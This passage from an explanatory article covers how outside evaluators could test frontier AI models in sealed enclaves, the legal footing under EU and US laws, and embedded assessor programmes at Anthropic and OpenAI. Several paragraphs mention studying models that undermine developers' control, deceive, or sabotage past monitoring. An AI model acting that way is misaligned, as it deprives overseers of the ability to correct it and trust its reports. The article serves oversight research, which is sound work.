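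The software would also need scrutiny before a regulator could rely on it. The developers proved the protocol's properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but Pogorelec reports that they do not guarantee that their paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

Another method is to repeat a sample of the computations. The *AViD Workshop* account describes researchers who rerun a model on logged prompts and compare the new outputs with the originals. GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, which complicates the comparison, though one group has built a prototype that handles this. The rerun could take place in an enclave, so nobody outside the company would need the weights. However, the comparison would depend on complete logs, which the model's owner keeps.

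### Who runs the machine, and who keeps the list?

An evaluator could easily add the independent verifier that the Gemini pilot lacked. An independent host is harder to find, because the model owner would have to send its weights to another organization's facility.

Locks and contracts may not be enough to persuade an owner to do that, because physical attacks have become so cheap. Speakers at the AViD workshop discussed enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it, and sensors that measure a chip's power consumption from outside. The sensors show only roughly what the chip is doing, which can be an advantage when the owner worries about leaks. According to the workshop's account, attestations alone would probably not be enough against a state that controls the data centre. A locked cage with cameras from both companies might be enough for a test they agree on, but none of the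 demonstrations tried anything like it.

A regime with dozens of tests a year would also need a public list of reference values, which are the hashes of approved software, and somebody to maintain it. Each security fix changes the software's hash, so the maintainer has to add the new value and decide how soon to withdraw the old one. Withdrawing it immediately stops tests on any host that hasn't installed the fix, while waiting lets a dishonest host keep using the flawed version. None of the projects has produced such a list for evaluations.

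### Rules for choosing, publishing and appealing

The Gemini pilot published no score, and nobody had promised one. A working regime would need to set, before each test, what the evaluator will publish regardless of the result. Otherwise, the scores that get published will tend to be the good ones.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, concerns outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Several of its conditions would also suit sealed tests. Evaluators should keep editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Companies should get only a limited time to request redactions, and only for specific reasons such as security or privacy. Evaluators should also have protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

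The forum, an association of evaluators, also has a more detailed standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in it. He writes that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his example, a man evaluates his sister's AI company while she offers him a job at four times his salary. The man also worries that the company won't invite him back after a bad report. Bak-Coleman says the standard cannot address that worry. Encryption can't either, because an evaluator who hopes to return can choose easier questions before the enclave starts. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning evaluators itself.

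Secrecy also makes it hard to resolve disputes about a result. Suppose a model fails by two questions and its owner suspects a mistake in the answer key. The owner can't see the questions, and in the 2024 test the enclave deleted everything except the result. Deletion protects both sides' secrets, but it also destroys the evidence needed for an appeal.

The enclave could instead encrypt a record of the questions, answers and marks with a random key $K$. It would pick a random string $K_1$ of the same length, give $K_1$ to the evaluator, and give the owner

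$$K_2 = K \oplus K_1,$$

where $\oplus$ flips each bit of $K$ wherever $K_1$ has a 1. Neither string alone reveals anything about $K$, but an arbitrator who receives both can combine them and read the record. A party that expects to lose might refuse to hand over its string, so the rules would have to treat a refusal as a concession. The arbitrator would also need to be someone the evaluator trusts with the questions.

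### Does any law require this?

The EU's AI Act comes closest to such a regime. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them and document adversarial testing, which the providers can do themselves. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate such a model or appoint independent experts to do it, and request access through the provider's interface or "further appropriate technical means". The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access.

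The Act does not mention enclaves, but they seem to fit its phrase about other technical means. An enclave could let the Commission's experts keep their prompts secret from the provider. It is less clear whether the Commission could insist on one against the provider's wishes, since the provider might offer ordinary access and argue that this was sufficient.

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for independent outside evaluators in addition to internal tests. It exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and companies that look for a qualified evaluator but can't find one. The code doesn't require evaluators to keep their questions secret from the company. But sealed tests might make the second exemption harder to use, since some evaluators might take part only if their questions stay private.

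California's SB 53 requires less. Large developers have to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they have to say to what extent outside evaluators took part. A developer can comply without letting anyone test the model. An enclave's signed record could support what a developer reports, but the law doesn't require one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the Californian law closely and doesn't create a right to a sealed test either.

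Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing rules on performance measurement, evidence-based policy and procurement already give governments the authority for rigorous, continuing evaluation, so they need not wait for new laws. This authority seems most useful when a government is the customer. An agency could refuse to buy a model unless its developer accepts a sealed test, but that would give it no leverage over developers that sell only to others or keep their best models for internal use.

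### People inside the company

While enclaves were still being piloted, developers adopted a different method in the autumn of 2026. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that in September the leaders of several companies called for controlling the pace of AI development and promised, as a first step, to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

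Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving such access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to study the material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on equipment the company supplies.

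OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and covers four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards a model for undermining its developers' control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar problems. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, a company that studies models' inner workings, will analyse them during training.

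Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, which includes intermediate versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. An enclave would hide nearly all of this. Only one of Apollo's questions, whether tests can bring out the behaviour, resembles one an evaluator could investigate by sending secret prompts to a sealed model. The others depend on records of how the company trained and used the model.

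METR had already tried assessing companies instead of single models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies shared their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals, independently of any public release, so it avoids testing too late, at least if the intervals are short enough.

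#### What the assessors can publish

The companies keep considerable control over these reports. In METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the redacted material was important to METR's conclusions. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but can't judge it for themselves.

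Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on every request for more access. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. This restriction is serious because examining such models is one of the main reasons to place people inside a company. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

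Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

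Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from many safety researchers, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings.

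#### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make evaluators' results useful now that the companies have promised to let them in. The title is right that access alone is not evidence. If assessors spend four months in a company and find nothing alarming, there may have been nothing to find, or they may have looked in the wrong place or lacked the time or skill to recognise what they saw. A reader can't tell which unless the assessors' report explains what they looked for and how likely they were to find it. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

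Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* proposes that developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. For example, a developer might claim that its monitoring catches at least 95% of sabotage attempts. Evaluators could stage 200 attempts and count how many the monitoring missed. If it missed 30, it would have caught only 85%, contradicting the claim. Other evaluators could repeat the test. But to stage the attempts realistically, evaluators would have to work within the developer's own systems.

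A sealed test is stronger than testing on a company's equipment when the evaluator wants to keep questions secret, which is generally impossible on machines the company controls. Government evaluators with classified material would have particular trouble working on those machines. A sealed test also lets an evaluator test several companies' models on the same questions under the same conditions, which makes the scores easier to compare than reports by different teams with different access.

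Embedded assessors and enclaves would work well together. A METR employee inside Anthropic could identify the newest model in internal use, record the hash of its weights and later compare it with the model that customers receive. An enclave could then test the file with that hash on questions Anthropic has never seen. Nobody has announced such a combination. It would reduce the need for cryptographic proofs of which model is running, because the employee could check, but outsiders would have to trust that employee. The forum's letter and Transluce both say that embedded assessors should add to other forms of oversight rather than replace them.

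### Who is building further

The largest known grant for this work comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, the foundation behind many of its grants, lists \$10,943,400 over two years for OpenMined to work on PySyft and enclaves for evaluating frontier models. Open Philanthropy's *OpenMined software for AI audits* records an earlier grant of \$6 million. One funder has therefore committed almost \$17 million, a lot for open-source software of this kind. But a permanent regime would eventually need fees from developers or public money, because a two-year grant can't sustain it.

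In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American government's standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the partners will study evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential, and that the results will inform voluntary standards. These standards could include the shared reference values the demonstrations lacked. But the announcement's examples of what to measure are AI's effects on the workforce and productivity, so it is unclear how much of the work will concern dangerous abilities.

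The British programme is broader and seems to be at an earlier stage. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) invited companies and researchers to submit ideas by the end of February. Its possible research topics include ways to verify that a system runs exactly the approved weights, and confidential computing that resists side channels (leaks through things like timing or memory use). These topics address two of the biggest gaps in the demonstrations. The document is a call for information and offers no contracts, but the government says the responses will shape technical pilots in the near term. The AI Security Institute takes part in the programme and has experience with enclaves from the 2024 test.

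### A regulator asks for a sealed test

Suppose a company is about to release a trillion-parameter model, and the European Commission wants to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Commission appoints a national institute to test it, and the institute does not want the company to see its test questions.

The European Commission could order an evaluation today if the model is classified as having systemic risk and the other conditions of Article 92 of the EU AI Act are met. Its power to require an enclave is less certain, so it would be wise to get the company's agreement to use one. A Californian regulator would need the company's agreement to run any test.

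The institute could already write its questions on its own computers. It could also name the model version it wants, but it would have no technical way to confirm that the company had supplied that version. If the company already has embedded assessors, one of them could compare the file's hash with the company's records, but current agreements might not allow the assessor to share the result with the institute.

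A model of this size could fit on one server with eight Blackwell GPUs. A cloud company other than the model's owner could provide the server, and the institute could verify its attestation independently. But the owner might reasonably refuse to send the weights to another company's building until somebody had dealt with the physical attacks.

Both sides would then have to approve the code. They could do this today if they found a reviewer whom both trust. The Gemini pilot's participants published no timings, so nobody can say how long approval would take. A review of several months would effectively ban a company from releasing its model next week, so the Commission would probably have to arrange most of the review before any particular model was ready.

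Running a fixed list of questions would be straightforward. The institute's staff could grade the answers themselves, as AVERI did, or put a grading model in the enclave. With automatic grading, the enclave could sign the score and publish it in a log, much as the Cambridge prototype did with a small model. To have the model plan an experiment over several days with software tools, the institute would first have to build much of the system.

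If the score was alarming, Article 93 would allow the Commission to have the company restrict or withdraw the model. The company might reply that it had since retrained the model and solved the problem. The institute could test the new file the same way, but neither it nor the Commission could yet verify from outside that customers were getting that file.
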